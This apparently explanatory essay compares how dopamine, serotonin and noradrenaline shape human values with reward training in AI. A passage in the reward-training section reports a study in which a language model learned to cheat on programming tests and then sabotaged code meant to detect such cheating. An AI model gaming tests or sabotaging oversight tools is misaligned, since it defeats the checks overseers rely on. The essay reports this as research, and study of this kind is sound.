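Avery and Krichmar give several reasons to think the prediction-error account is incomplete. Dopamine neurons react to striking events that bring no reward, and they respond to cues faster than a prediction from the prefrontal cortex could plausibly reach them. When researchers deplete animals of dopamine, the animals perform tasks poorly but their learning is largely intact, which is the hardest finding to reconcile with the account. Dopamine may therefore matter less for learning that a lever brings juice than for motivating the animal to press it.

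This fits a distinction between wanting something and liking it. According to the review *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework*, rapid changes in dopamine track how much people want a reward more closely than how much they enjoy it, though the brain-imaging studies of patients are small.

Dopamine could both teach and motivate, but the two roles would affect values differently. If dopamine only motivates, a change in what someone pursues should fade when dopamine returns to normal, whereas if it also teaches, the change should persist. Patients who start and then stop taking drugs that act on dopamine offer a rough test.

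### Gambling, shopping and Parkinson's drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, which makes movement slow and stiff. Doctors treat it with levodopa or with dopamine agonists, drugs that activate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients on agonists start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively, often with no history of doing so. Doctors call these behaviors impulse control disorders.

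The largest survey, by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, dates from 2010. The researchers interviewed 3,090 patients selected at random during clinic visits in the United States and Canada, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. The main result, in the first row below, comes from Penn Medicine, Weintraub's institution. The other rows come from an earlier conference report in MDedge.

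| Disorder | On agonists | Not on agonists |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17.1% | 6.9% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behavior | 4.4% | 1.7% |

Gambling, the fourth disorder, was also more common among patients on agonists, but most patients on the drugs had no disorder. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* (Witt, Levin and colleagues, 2024) lists a history of alcohol or gambling addiction, younger age, male sex and depression among the risk factors. The drugs seem to act on tendencies that differ from person to person.

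The survey covered a single point in time, had support from a drug manufacturer, and did not assign drugs at random. Younger patients, who are more prone to these disorders anyway, are more likely to get agonists. But the disease alone does not seem to explain the result. *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* reports that 17.5 percent of 103 untreated patients showed some sign of a disorder on a screening questionnaire, about the same rate as healthy people. None met the full diagnostic criteria.

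A French study led by Jean-Christophe Corvol followed 411 Parkinson's patients, 306 of whom had no impulse control disorder at the start, for about three years on average. The American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018) reports that 52 percent of patients who had ever taken a dopamine agonist developed a disorder within five years, compared with 12 percent of those who never had. The 12 percent figure is rough because so few patients had never taken the drugs, and Corvol (2019), in the summary to *Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, gives it a margin of error from 5 to 30 percent. Higher doses and longer treatment were each associated with higher risk, which is better evidence that the drugs are responsible than a comparison of users with non-users. Levodopa showed no strong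 association.

The prediction-error account could explain the difference between the drugs. Levodopa has to become dopamine before it acts, but an agonist stimulates the receptors whatever the dopamine neurons are doing. When a bet loses, dopamine should dip. If an agonist keeps the receptors active through the dip, the patient learns normally from wins but too little from losses.

Take a bet that wins 8 one time in ten and loses 1 the other nine times. It loses 0.1 on average, and a learner who gives wins and losses their full weight will end up with an estimate close to −0.1. If losses change the estimate only half as much as they should, it settles where the two pulls balance:

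0.1 × (8 − V) = 0.5 × 0.9 × (V + 1), so V ≈ 0.64

The gambler now expects a profit from a losing bet, and further losses won't correct the mistake.

Some evidence supports this explanation. *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* notes that Parkinson's medication can impair the unlearning of old associations. In brain-imaging studies described in *The role of dopamine in risk taking*, patients with impulse control disorders favored risky gambles more than other patients did and had weaker prediction-error signals in two areas of the cortex. However, the agonist rotigotine, which a skin patch delivers steadily, carries a lower risk than pramipexole or ropinirole. If filling in the dips were the whole explanation, a steady supply should be at least as harmful. Witt and colleagues also list weakened impulse control as a possible cause.

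### What happens when patients stop the drugs

Most patients improve, but often slowly. The French team followed 30 people with a disorder who stopped taking agonists. Half were free of it after a year, and Witt and colleagues report that about 30 percent still had one after two years. In another study they cite, 80 percent of patients recovered after lowering the dose and all recovered after stopping. No randomized trial has tested lowering the dose or stopping, and some patients can't stop because their movement worsens or they develop a withdrawal syndrome.

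The slow recovery suggests that more than motivation is involved. An agonist clears from the body within days, so if it only made gambling more tempting while present, the gambling should stop almost at once. A recovery that takes a year suggests a learned habit that fades gradually. This inference is uncertain because many of these patients kept taking levodopa, and an established gambling habit can sustain itself.

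Results from a longer study seem worse, but mostly because treatment continued. Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues (2024), in *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, followed 78 affected patients for an average of 4.4 years. At the end, 54 percent still had a disorder, and the researchers suggest treating these disorders as chronic. But stopping the agonist was considered for only 19 percent of the patients, and cutting the dose by more than half for 13 percent, so many presumably kept taking it. A large European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, found that most compulsive behaviors were more common in people taking agonists than in people who had stopped.

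It is harder to say whether the patients' values changed. The neurologist Laura Boylan, quoted by the American Academy of Neurology, says that some patients may be too ashamed to tell their doctor, while others may not consider the behavior a problem. A man ashamed of gambling away his savings probably still has his old priorities and is acting against them. If he sees nothing wrong with it, his priorities may have changed. Witt and colleagues note that patients may feel no distress about these behaviors and may even feel some satisfaction. They also note isolated cases of compulsive stealing. But these studies recorded symptoms and did not measure values, so they can't show whether a compulsive shopper also became less honest or less concerned for her family in matters unrelated to shopping.

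### Inborn rewards as an anchor

If disturbing the reward signal can change what people pursue, an undisturbed signal may help keep their goals the same. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's account of the brain supports this argument. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum and starts life with almost no knowledge, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which genes largely build in advance. The steering subsystem does not represent concepts such as mortgages or elections, but it has circuits for pain, hunger and, Byrnes argues, some social feelings, and these determine which experiences are rewarding.

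Imagine a man whose new colleagues convince him that friends are a waste of time. He now expects an evening with friends to be worth 2, but his inborn circuits still make it worth 9. Each evening he spends with them produces a positive prediction error, and the gap between his estimate and the real reward shrinks:

gap after n evenings = first gap × (1 − α)ⁿ

With α at 0.1, the gap of 7 falls to about 2.4 after ten evenings and 0.3 after thirty, when he expects 8.7. As long as the source of reward stays the same, experience will keep returning his estimates to roughly the same levels whenever an argument or a bad month shifts them.

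The pull stops if he no longer sees his friends at all, because he then gets no prediction errors to correct his estimate. And if the reward itself changes, the same formula moves his estimate to the new level just as fast. The Parkinson's cases can be read this way, since the drug acts between the source of reward and the circuits that learn from it.

A more serious difficulty is that the argument works best for things the brainstem can plausibly detect, such as warmth and company. It is much less obvious how an inborn circuit could detect honesty, especially when a lie brings praise. Byrnes answers that social instincts, such as wanting the approval of people one admires, produce moral motives indirectly, but he regards how those instincts work as an open problem. Inborn circuits may therefore stabilize a person's liking for company much more than her honesty.

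### Values learned from other people

Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, puts much less weight on inborn reward. He argues that human values are mostly concepts people absorb from their culture, especially through language. A child hears thousands of conversations about what is fair or selfish, and her cortex learns these concepts as it learns any others, by predicting what she will hear and see. Reward comes in later, when praise and blame attach good or bad feelings to concepts she already has, and she comes to plan by asking what a fair person would do.

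On this view, inborn rewards are strong when someone is hungry or in pain but give little guidance once basic needs are met, as they are most of the time for people in rich countries. People are then guided mainly by a sense of what they ought to do. The cortex can also affect its own training, because it sends signals to the regions that produce dopamine. This is how a person can fear a real snake but not a photograph of one. In the same way, living up to an ideal might become rewarding even though no inborn circuit responds to the ideal itself.

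Values of this kind would be easier to change. Millidge holds that the brain has no protected place to store them, so new experience can alter any part of the system. A good feeling can also spread between ideas that people often mention together, which is how he explains much of the power of propaganda. He calls his account speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

The long-term surveys in the previous section suggest that most adults' priorities change slowly. An inborn anchor would produce this pattern, but so would a stable culture, in which the same family, newspapers and colleagues keep repeating the same ideas. Studying people who move to a very different culture would be a better test, because they keep their inborn circuits but lose the old reinforcement. Differences between people are easier for Millidge to explain, since one person may put tradition first and another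 put it last although both have much the same brainstem.

The accounts are compatible if they apply to different values. Inborn reward may do the most to preserve concern for one's children or dislike of pain, while honesty and tolerance may depend more on what other people keep teaching. Runs of good or bad surprises may also affect mood, which may temporarily change how rewarding everything seems.

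### Reward training in AI

Psychologists' animal data inspired temporal-difference learning. Engineers used it to train machines, and neuroscientists recognized it in the firing of dopamine neurons. Reward training for language models uses the same kind of error. The model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and the training program subtracts an expected score to get the error. In one common method, the expected score is the average for several answers to the same question. If four answers score 4, 6, 6 and 8, the average is 6 and the errors are −2, 0, 0 and +2. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make the best answer more likely and the worst one less likely.

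The source of reward is very different in engineered systems, where, as Schultz and colleagues point out, design goals determine what counts as reward. Developers can replace a grader overnight, and the formula that pulled the man back to his friends will then pull the model toward whatever the new grader rewards. This lets them correct a bad value, which nobody can do by editing a person's brainstem. But reward will keep a model's values good and stable only if the grader is good and the company's policy stays steady.

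The signal also stops when training ends. If a user writes "that was a terrible answer," the complaint may improve the next reply, but it produces no prediction error to learn from, so ordinary use doesn't retrain the model's priorities after a lapse. A run of lucky wins might also give a patient on pramipexole a lasting taste for gambling, but it can't do this to the model, because the model's weights don't change during use.

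Reward training can also teach more than intended. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported an example in November 2025. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where it could cheat, for example by making the program quit early in a way that looked like success. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to those tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 percent of the time, even though no grader had rewarded sabotage.

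When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable on these tasks, the model still cheated, but it showed far less of the other misbehavior. The graders rewarded the same tricks with or without this wording, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. What the model learned from the reward depended on whether the surrounding text presented the trick as a permitted shortcut or as dishonesty. At least for language models, this fits Millidge's view that reward acts on concepts the learner already has.

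## Serotonin and the cost of harming others

A single dose of a drug can change within hours how people weigh money against a stranger's pain, whereas learning from reward takes repeated experience. Such drug experiments are the most direct evidence that neuromodulators affect how much a moral value counts in a decision.

### Money for shocks

In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) tested two drugs on healthy adults in London. In one experiment, 89 people took either a placebo or 30 milligrams of the antidepressant citalopram. Citalopram is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), which keeps serotonin active for longer after neurons release it. In the other, 86 people took either a placebo or levodopa, which raises dopamine. Participants could not tell which they had taken.

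The researchers first adjusted an electric shock for each person until it was mildly painful but bearable. Each participant then made 172 choices between less money with fewer shocks and more money with more shocks. The participant always got the money, but the shocks were for the participant in half the choices and for an anonymous stranger in the other half. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the researchers carried it out.

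People on placebo were willing to give up about 10p more per shock to protect the stranger than to protect themselves. Crockett and colleagues call this pattern hyperaltruism. They described each person's choices with the equation

ΔV = (1 − κ) × Lm × Δm − κ × Ls × Δs

Here Δm and Δs are the extra money and extra shocks that come with switching from the default option to the alternative, and ΔV is how attractive the switch is. The harm-aversion parameter, κ, sets how much shocks count relative to money. When κ is 0, a person accepts any number of shocks for a profit, and when it is close to 1, she gives up large sums to prevent a single shock. Each participant has one κ for her own shocks and another for the stranger's. Lm and Ls account for people's tendency to mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. They equal 1 for a gain, such as more money or fewer shocks, and a separate number,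 λ, for a loss.

Suppose a participant can earn £6 more if the stranger gets 10 more shocks. To keep the arithmetic simple, money is in pounds and λ is 1.

| κ for the stranger | ΔV | Price of one shock, κ / (1 − κ) | Chance of accepting (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 × 6 − 0.30 × 10 = +1.2 | 43p | 77% |
| 0.42 | 0.58 × 6 − 0.42 × 10 = −0.72 | 72p | 33% |

The offer pays 60p per shock, so it is attractive at the first setting and unattractive at the second. The last column comes from the same formula as the choice between cafés in the first section. Both settings are invented, but they give prices close to those in the citalopram experiment:

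| Who gets the shock | Price per shock on placebo | Price per shock on citalopram | Fewer shocks chosen on citalopram |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 35p | 60p | 30 |
| The stranger | 44p | 73p | 35 |

Crockett and colleagues write that the drug "nearly doubled" these prices, though the increases were about 71 and 66 percent. The effect was larger in lighter people, who got more of the drug per kilogram, but body weight may correlate with other differences in brain chemistry.

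Mood does not seem to explain the result. The researchers asked about 16 feelings before and after the task. People on citalopram felt somewhat more feeble, troubled and incompetent, but none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of feelings tested. When the researchers controlled for these three feelings, the effect on choices remained significant, but only barely. Citalopram also did not change how strong a shock had to be before it hurt.

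It is less clear that the drug strengthened a specifically moral concern. It raised the amount participants would pay to prevent their own pain by about as much as the amount they would pay to prevent the stranger's, so it seems to have made them more averse to harm in general. But κ weighs shocks against money, so it would also rise if participants cared less about money, and the prices alone are not enough to tell which change occurred.

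### What levodopa did

Levodopa did not significantly change the price of a shock to either recipient, but it narrowed the gap between the two prices. People on levodopa were not significantly more protective of the stranger than of themselves, and they chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than people on placebo did. A general loss of interest in money can't explain this, since it would affect both prices.

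The evidence for levodopa is weaker than for citalopram. If levodopa had no effect, a change in the gap at least this large would still occur about 4 times in 100. A direct comparison also did not show that the two drugs affected the gap differently, so citalopram may have affected it too.

Crockett and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may spare a stranger because they can't be sure how much the shocks hurt someone else, and dopamine may make them feel more certain. Participants took longer to make choices about the stranger, and levodopa reduced this delay. Alternatively, learning that the shocks will go to someone else may produce a dopamine prediction error because it is good news, and levodopa may amplify that error. The researchers note that the first explanation would probably involve the prefrontal cortex and the second the striatum, so brain imaging could help decide between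 them.

A change in this gap also doesn't necessarily reflect a change in selfishness. Treating a stranger better than oneself is unequal, so a drug that made people dislike inequality more would reduce hyperaltruism. Crockett and colleagues cite an experiment in which raising background dopamine made people more averse to inequality.

### Moral dilemmas and unfair offers

The shock experiments followed several years of work on hypothetical dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. In another, flipping a switch diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills one worker. People approve of flipping the switch much more often than of pushing the man, although either act saves five people and kills one.

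In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Crockett and three colleagues gave volunteers citalopram, a placebo and atomoxetine, which acts on noradrenaline. There were 24 participants, according to NEJM Clinician, and each took all three. On citalopram, participants were more likely to judge it forbidden to harm one person to save several, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid, as in the footbridge case. The effect was stronger in people who scored high on empathy.

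*Normal Human Variation*, a philosophical paper on human enhancement, points out that the evidence concerns one unusual kind of dilemma. This evidence does not show that serotonin makes people reject the greater good in general. A strong reluctance to injure people may also have better consequences over a lifetime, even if it leads to a worse result in the footbridge dilemma.

The wording of the dilemmas may also have affected people's answers. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) describes an experiment without drugs in which negative emotions made people more likely to answer "not permissible" whether the question was about harming one person or about refusing to. Serotonin is involved in holding back from action under threat, so citalopram might have made people say no to whatever action they were asked about. The shock experiment was better designed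 in this respect, because pressing a key increased the number of shocks in half the choices and reduced it in the other half, and an effect on impulsive action could not account for the results.

Other experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People typically reject offers below about 30 percent of the total, which costs them money but punishes the proposer. Citalopram made participants reject fewer unfair offers.

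Researchers can also reduce the brain's production of serotonin for some hours through acute tryptophan depletion. The brain makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid that comes only from food, so participants fast and then drink a mixture of amino acids that lacks it. Siegel and Crockett report that people rejected more unfair offers after depletion, the opposite of citalopram's effect. Neither treatment changed participants' mood or their judgments of how fair the offers were. One would expect these results if serotonin changes how much weight people give to fairness without changing what they believe is fair.

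In brain imaging after serotonin depletion, fair offers produced less activity in the lower part of the striatum, which responds to rewards. Rejecting unfair offers produced more activity in the upper part, and this increase was largest in the people who began to reject more offers. Low serotonin may therefore make fairness less rewarding and retaliation more rewarding.

### How well the findings hold up

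Several later experiments point in the same direction. In *Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition*, Hobbs, Murphy and colleagues (2020) gave 41 healthy people a placebo or a single 20-milligram dose of citalopram and had them play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other but both lose out if both do so. The citalopram group cooperated about 20 percentage points more often, with a margin of error from 2 to 37, and the two groups' moods did not differ. Hobbs and colleagues had registered the study in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards. However, the sample was small, and the results did not support the study's other main prediction, that the drug would make people process information about themselves more positively.

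Depletion has also made people behave more aggressively in other games. In *Acute tryptophan depletion in healthy subjects increases preferences for negative reciprocity* (Bengart, Gruendler and Vogt, 2021), depleted players more often acted aggressively when they expected aggression, and mood did not explain the difference. In *Serotonin and Social Norms* (2014), players harvested points from a shared resource that could run out. Eight of 16 depleted players exhausted it, compared with 2 of 16 in the control group.

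However, these games measure more than concern for others. Someone may cooperate because she expects her partner to, or because she is thinking further ahead. *A neurobiological perspective on social influence* (2022) offers the second reason as one explanation of serotonin's effect on cooperation. This explanation would fit Doya's proposal about serotonin, and it would not require any change in how much people care about one another.

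Other results fit less well with a simple rule that more serotonin makes people kinder. Kanen, Arntz and colleagues (2021), in *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions*, showed 73 volunteers cartoons of people suffering unjust harm and asked them to imagine being the victim or the person responsible. Depleting serotonin strengthened emotional reactions overall. Highly empathic people felt more guilt, while people with more psychopathic traits felt more annoyance. Lower serotonin might therefore make some people more careful about harm and others more hostile.

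Some experiments have not found the expected effect. In *Tryptophan supplementation and the response to unfairness in healthy volunteers*, Cerit, Schuur and colleagues (2015) gave 47 people extra tryptophan or a placebo for six days. The supplement had no significant overall effect in the ultimatum game, and rejections moved in the opposite direction to the researchers' prediction.

Researchers cannot directly measure serotonin between the neurons of a living person without invasive methods. *The serotonin theory of depression* (2022), a review of earlier reviews, questions whether tryptophan depletion reliably lowers brain serotonin and lists other effects of the procedure that might explain its results. Kanen and colleagues warn that single doses of SSRIs can reduce serotonin in some of the brain areas that receive it, although researchers usually assume that these doses raise it.

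Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, offer only indirect support for the idea that serotonin affects harm aversion. Siegel and Crockett cite one of 175 samples with more than 6,500 people, which found that lower serotonin reliably goes with more aggression but couldn't explain why results differed so much between studies. In another, Mkrtchian and colleagues found that raising serotonin made people hold back more when they faced punishment, by about a third of a standard deviation, in the six studies that tested each person both on and off the drug. Both findings make an effect on harm aversion more plausible, but neither meta-analysis pooled tests of how much people would pay to spare someone else pain.

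The evidence makes it fairly likely that a sudden change in serotonin affects how readily people harm or punish others, at least in the laboratory. The size of the effect is much less certain. The prices of 44p and 73p come from a single experiment in young adults, which does not seem to have been replicated exactly. The evidence that levodopa reduces concern for strangers is even weaker.

### Weeks of treatment

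People usually take SSRIs for months, and the effect of a single dose may not last that long. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023) gave 66 healthy people either a placebo or escitalopram, the active half of citalopram, for an average of 26 days. The drug had no significant effect on their moral judgments or on how they played the ultimatum game.

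Blood tests confirmed that the participants had taken the drug, and it did affect them in other ways. Their choices depended less on earlier rewards and penalties, which Langley and colleagues connect with the emotional blunting that many patients report. *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (2025) found that healthy people learned less from punishment after the same length of treatment. In Mkrtchian and colleagues' pooled studies, raising serotonin had the opposite effect.

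Longer treatment may even weaken people's reaction to the pain of others. In *Antidepressant treatment, not depression, leads to reductions in behavioral and neural responses* (2019), 29 depressed patients felt less distress at other people's pain after three months on antidepressants than before. Their responses to painful shocks they received themselves had not changed. But the study compared them with healthy people rather than patients on a placebo, so recovery from depression could explain the change. People who feel less distress at others' pain are also not necessarily more willing to cause it.

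The length of treatment can't explain every difference. Siegel and Crockett describe a study in which people cooperated more after two weeks on citalopram, and Cerit and colleagues' null result came after only six days. Langley and colleagues' moral task also differed from choosing real shocks for real money. The best test would be to give the same people the shock task after their first dose and again after a month of treatment.

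### Antidepressants and personality

Antidepressants may have more lasting effects on personality. Researchers have mostly studied neuroticism (the tendency to feel anxious, sad or irritable) and extraversion (the tendency to be outgoing and cheerful). Depression complicates the research because a patient who has stopped feeling hopeless will describe herself differently even if her underlying character is the same.

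Tony Tang of Northwestern University and his colleagues tried to separate the two in *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009). They randomly assigned patients with moderate to severe depression to paroxetine, another SSRI (120 people), a placebo (60) or cognitive therapy, a talking treatment (60). After eight weeks, the placebo group's depression had improved 75 percent as much as the paroxetine group's, according to Psychiatric News' *SSRIs Produce Positive Changes in Two Personality Traits*, but its neuroticism and extraversion had hardly changed.

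The researchers also paired each placebo patient with a paroxetine patient whose depression had improved by the same amount. According to the Carlat Report's *Can SSRIs Change Personality*, neuroticism improved 3.5 times as much on paroxetine as on placebo, and extraversion 6.8 times as much. These ratios look large partly because the placebo group changed so little, but they suggest that relief from depression was not the whole explanation. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* (2016) likewise found that paroxetine reduced neuroticism more than placebo, even after allowing for changes in the psychological symptoms of depression.

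Serotonin isn't the only way to produce such a change, because cognitive therapy also improved both personality and depression. It is also unclear how SSRIs produce it. NIMH's *Effects on Personality May Be Mechanism of Antidepressant Effectiveness* notes that they may relieve depression by changing personality directly, or may act on a third factor that underlies both.

In people who aren't depressed, the effect seems to be small or absent. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* (Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial in which 80 healthy relatives of depressed patients took escitalopram or a placebo for four weeks. Neuroticism and extraversion did not differ significantly between the groups. Agreeableness, which includes kindness and trust, rose slightly on the drug, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of traits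 tested. The paper also cites an earlier trial in which 26 healthy people on paroxetine became more sociable over four weeks than 25 people on a placebo.

Personality traits are also different from values. A patient who becomes less anxious may go to more parties and speak up at work while ranking honesty, family and security as she did before. None of these trials included a values questionnaire like Schwartz's. All of them took their main measurements while people were still on the drug or had just finished it, so they can't show whether any change would last.

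### Psychedelics

Psychedelics such as psilocybin, the active compound in "magic mushrooms," activate the serotonin receptor 5-HT2A. A few doses may be followed by changes that last for months. In *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure* (2018), patients whose depression had resisted other treatment scored higher on openness and extraversion and lower on neuroticism three months after psilocybin therapy than before it. Openness here is a personality trait, meaning curiosity and interest in new ideas and experiences, and is distinct from Schwartz's group of values called openness to change.

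The patients in that study knew they were taking psilocybin, and no group took a placebo, so expectancy is a serious problem. Someone who has heard that psychedelics open the mind may report a more open mind afterwards, or may reinterpret her life in that light and behave differently. A placebo only partly solves this, since people can usually tell whether they have taken a psychedelic.

*Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* (2023) found that openness rose, and neuroticism and impulsivity fell, both in patients who had psilocybin therapy and in those who took escitalopram. The changes may therefore come from recovering, from the attention and support in a trial, or from something the two drugs share, so they are weak evidence that psychedelics have a special effect on values. A higher openness score also would not show that a patient had changed her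 politics or her moral priorities.

The short-term effects of psilocybin and MDMA on behavior look more like those of citalopram. *Psilocybin and MDMA reduce costly punishment in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) found that people on either drug rejected fewer unfair offers made to themselves. People on MDMA, which releases serotonin among other effects, did not reject significantly fewer unfair offers made to someone else. If the drug had simply made them care less about fairness, they would probably have rejected fewer of those offers too.

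Serotonin may also affect how firmly people hold beliefs. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists uncover how serotonin alters belief stickiness* describes a learning game in which hidden "seasons" alternated and players had to work out which one they were in. An SSRI made them less attached to their current belief. This could help someone adapt when the facts change, but a belief about the rules of a game is very different from a moral conviction.

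### Does serotonin keep the weight steady?

If one pill can raise the amount people will pay to spare a stranger pain from 44p to 73p, the weight they put on harm is not fixed. Seen this way, serotonin is a weakness, because a drug, or perhaps even an unusual diet, can change how a person treats others without giving her a reason to. If nobody intended the change, it would count as value drift in behavior, even if it wore off by the next morning. Researchers can similarly intervene in language models by adding an emotion vector, a direction that corresponds to an emotion, to the model's internal activity, as a later section describes.

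The brain regulates its own serotonin, and this may be why a person's concern about harming others stays much the same from day to day. Drugs can change that concern by disturbing serotonin, but this is consistent with serotonin keeping it steady when left alone. The steadiness might instead come from connections formed over years of learning, with serotonin adding only a temporary push when a drug disturbs it.

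Langley and colleagues describe evidence that the brain adjusts to an SSRI over time. In a meta-analysis they cite, serotonin concentrations fell during the first week of treatment and then rose over the following two. If such adjustments protect moral choices, the price people put on a shock should rise after the first dose and then return toward its old level while they are still taking the drug. The absence of any effect on moral judgment after 26 days fits this idea of regulation, but it could also mean that the test was too insensitive or that the original effect was smaller than it seemed.

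Crockett and colleagues' experiments can't settle whether neuromodulation stabilizes values because each participant did the task on only one day. They show that a drug changes the average price people put on harming others, but not how much one person's price normally varies or why. Keswani and colleagues' kidney allocation experiment suggests that a person's price may vary a good deal, since many people's moral weights shifted between sessions without any drug.

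A more informative study would measure the same people's κ every few days for several weeks, first without any drug and then during a treatment that disrupted the brain's regulation of serotonin but left its average level about the same. If regulation keeps the weight on harm steady, κ should vary more between sessions, even if its average does not change. If learned connections keep it steady, the variation should hardly change. A values questionnaire and an unrelated test of honesty, given before the treatment and again some weeks after it ended, would show whether only the weight on harm had changed or the person's priorities had too.

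## Noradrenaline, acetylcholine and when learning can overwrite values

A dose of citalopram may change how someone treats a stranger for an afternoon, but what she learns that afternoon can stay with her for years. As the café example in the first section showed, learning fast enough to notice a change also lets one bad day undo years of experience. Artificial networks have an extreme form of this problem, called catastrophic forgetting. A network trained to recognize birds and then trained only on cars may lose most of its ability to recognize birds, because both skills use the same weights and the new training adjusts them freely.

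No fixed learning rate resolves this conflict, because a learner should usually give a single surprise little weight, but a great deal if it is the first sign that the world has changed. According to an influential theory, acetylcholine and noradrenaline help the brain tell these cases apart.

### Bad luck or a changed world

Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, distinguish expected from unexpected uncertainty. Expected uncertainty comes from unreliability a person already knows about, such as a weather forecast's occasional errors. Unexpected uncertainty arises when events strongly contradict what she has learned, for example because the forecast suddenly became much less accurate. Yu and Dayan propose that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty.

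In the task they analyze, several colored arrows point left or right before a light appears on one side. One color predicts the side with a certain reliability, and the others are irrelevant. Now and then a different color becomes the useful one, without warning. An ideal observer would keep track of every color at once, which Yu and Dayan consider impractical for a brain. Their simpler learner assumes that one particular color is useful and keeps two numbers about it. Acetylcholine (ACh) stands for the estimated chance that this arrow points the wrong way, and noradrenaline (NA) for the estimated chance that another color has taken over. The learner's trust in the arrow is proportional to

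(1 − ACh) × (1 − NA)

so a rise in either chemical makes expectations count for less and new evidence count for more.

When the arrow turns out to be wrong, the learner has to decide between bad luck and a real change. If the old color is still the useful one, a miss has probability ACh. If it isn't, the arrow points the wrong way half the time by chance. A change is therefore the better explanation when NA × 0.5 is greater than (1 − NA) × ACh, which rearranges to Yu and Dayan's rule:

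NA > ACh / (0.5 + ACh)

For example, a user might have two weather apps that forecast either rain or no rain. The good app is normally wrong on 1 percent of days and the poor one on 30 percent. Each has a 0.5 percent chance of breaking down on any given day, and a broken app is right only half the time. The table shows how strongly the user should suspect a breakdown after a run of wrong forecasts, if she keeps her estimate of each app's normal error rate fixed.

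| Wrong forecasts in a row | Chance that the good app has broken | Chance that the poor app has broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% |
| 5 | over 99% | 13% |
| 9 | over 99% | 56% |

Two misses in a row are enough to give up on the good app, but it takes nine to give up on the poor one. If the good app is right the day after its first miss, suspicion falls from 20 percent to about 12, and another correct forecast roughly halves that. Suspicion therefore fades after a rare surprise, but a real change keeps producing misses until suspicion passes the threshold.

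Deciding that the world has changed also raises the learning rate. A user who has averaged an app's performance over 200 days shifts her estimate by about 1/200 of the error after one more day. If she decides that the situation is new and starts a fresh average, the fifth day shifts her estimate by a fifth of the error. In Yu and Dayan's model, the weight given to one outcome depends on a count of the trials since the last change, and they suggest that the prefrontal cortex keeps this count.

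Yu and Dayan also simulated a shortage of each chemical over 600 trials in which the useful color changed twice. With noradrenaline halved, the learner detected the first change late and did not respond to the second. Its acetylcholine level slowly rose instead, because it attributed the misses to an unreliable arrow. With acetylcholine halved, it treated ordinary misses as changes and kept abandoning a good arrow. Halving both did less harm than halving either alone, because the shortages partly offset each other. Some animal experiments fit this pattern. Rats given idazoxan, which raises noradrenaline, adapted sooner when the useful cues in a maze switched from spatial to visual. Yu and Dayan caution that such rats are not better learners in general, because inferring changes too readily is a disadvantage when nothing has changed.

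The theory is about beliefs, and extending it to values requires assuming that people learn their priorities partly from how acting on them turns out. If so, the balance between noradrenaline and acetylcholine could protect a woman's honesty from one occasion when telling the truth hurt her badly, but not from a year in an office where lying is routine and nobody objects. She would be right to suspect that circumstances had changed. To stay honest, she would need to update her beliefs about her colleagues without updating her priorities, but the model doesn't represent the two separately.

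### Bursts, background firing and gain

Noradrenaline can also affect behavior without any learning. Aston-Jones and Cohen (2005), in *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function*, give a formula for the response curve that noradrenaline makes steeper:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−gain × input))

With a gain of 1, an input of +1 produces an activation of 0.73 and an input of −1 produces 0.27. With a gain of 3, the same inputs produce 0.95 and 0.05.

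The effect of higher gain on behavior depends on how the noradrenaline neurons fire. In recordings from monkeys, these neurons fired in two modes. In the phasic mode, background firing was moderate, a burst followed each decision about something relevant to the task, and the monkeys responded accurately. In the tonic mode, background firing was high, the bursts disappeared, and the monkeys were easily distracted. Aston-Jones and Cohen argue that a burst raises gain at the right moment to carry out a decision, while high background firing makes the brain more responsive to everything, including things unrelated to the task.

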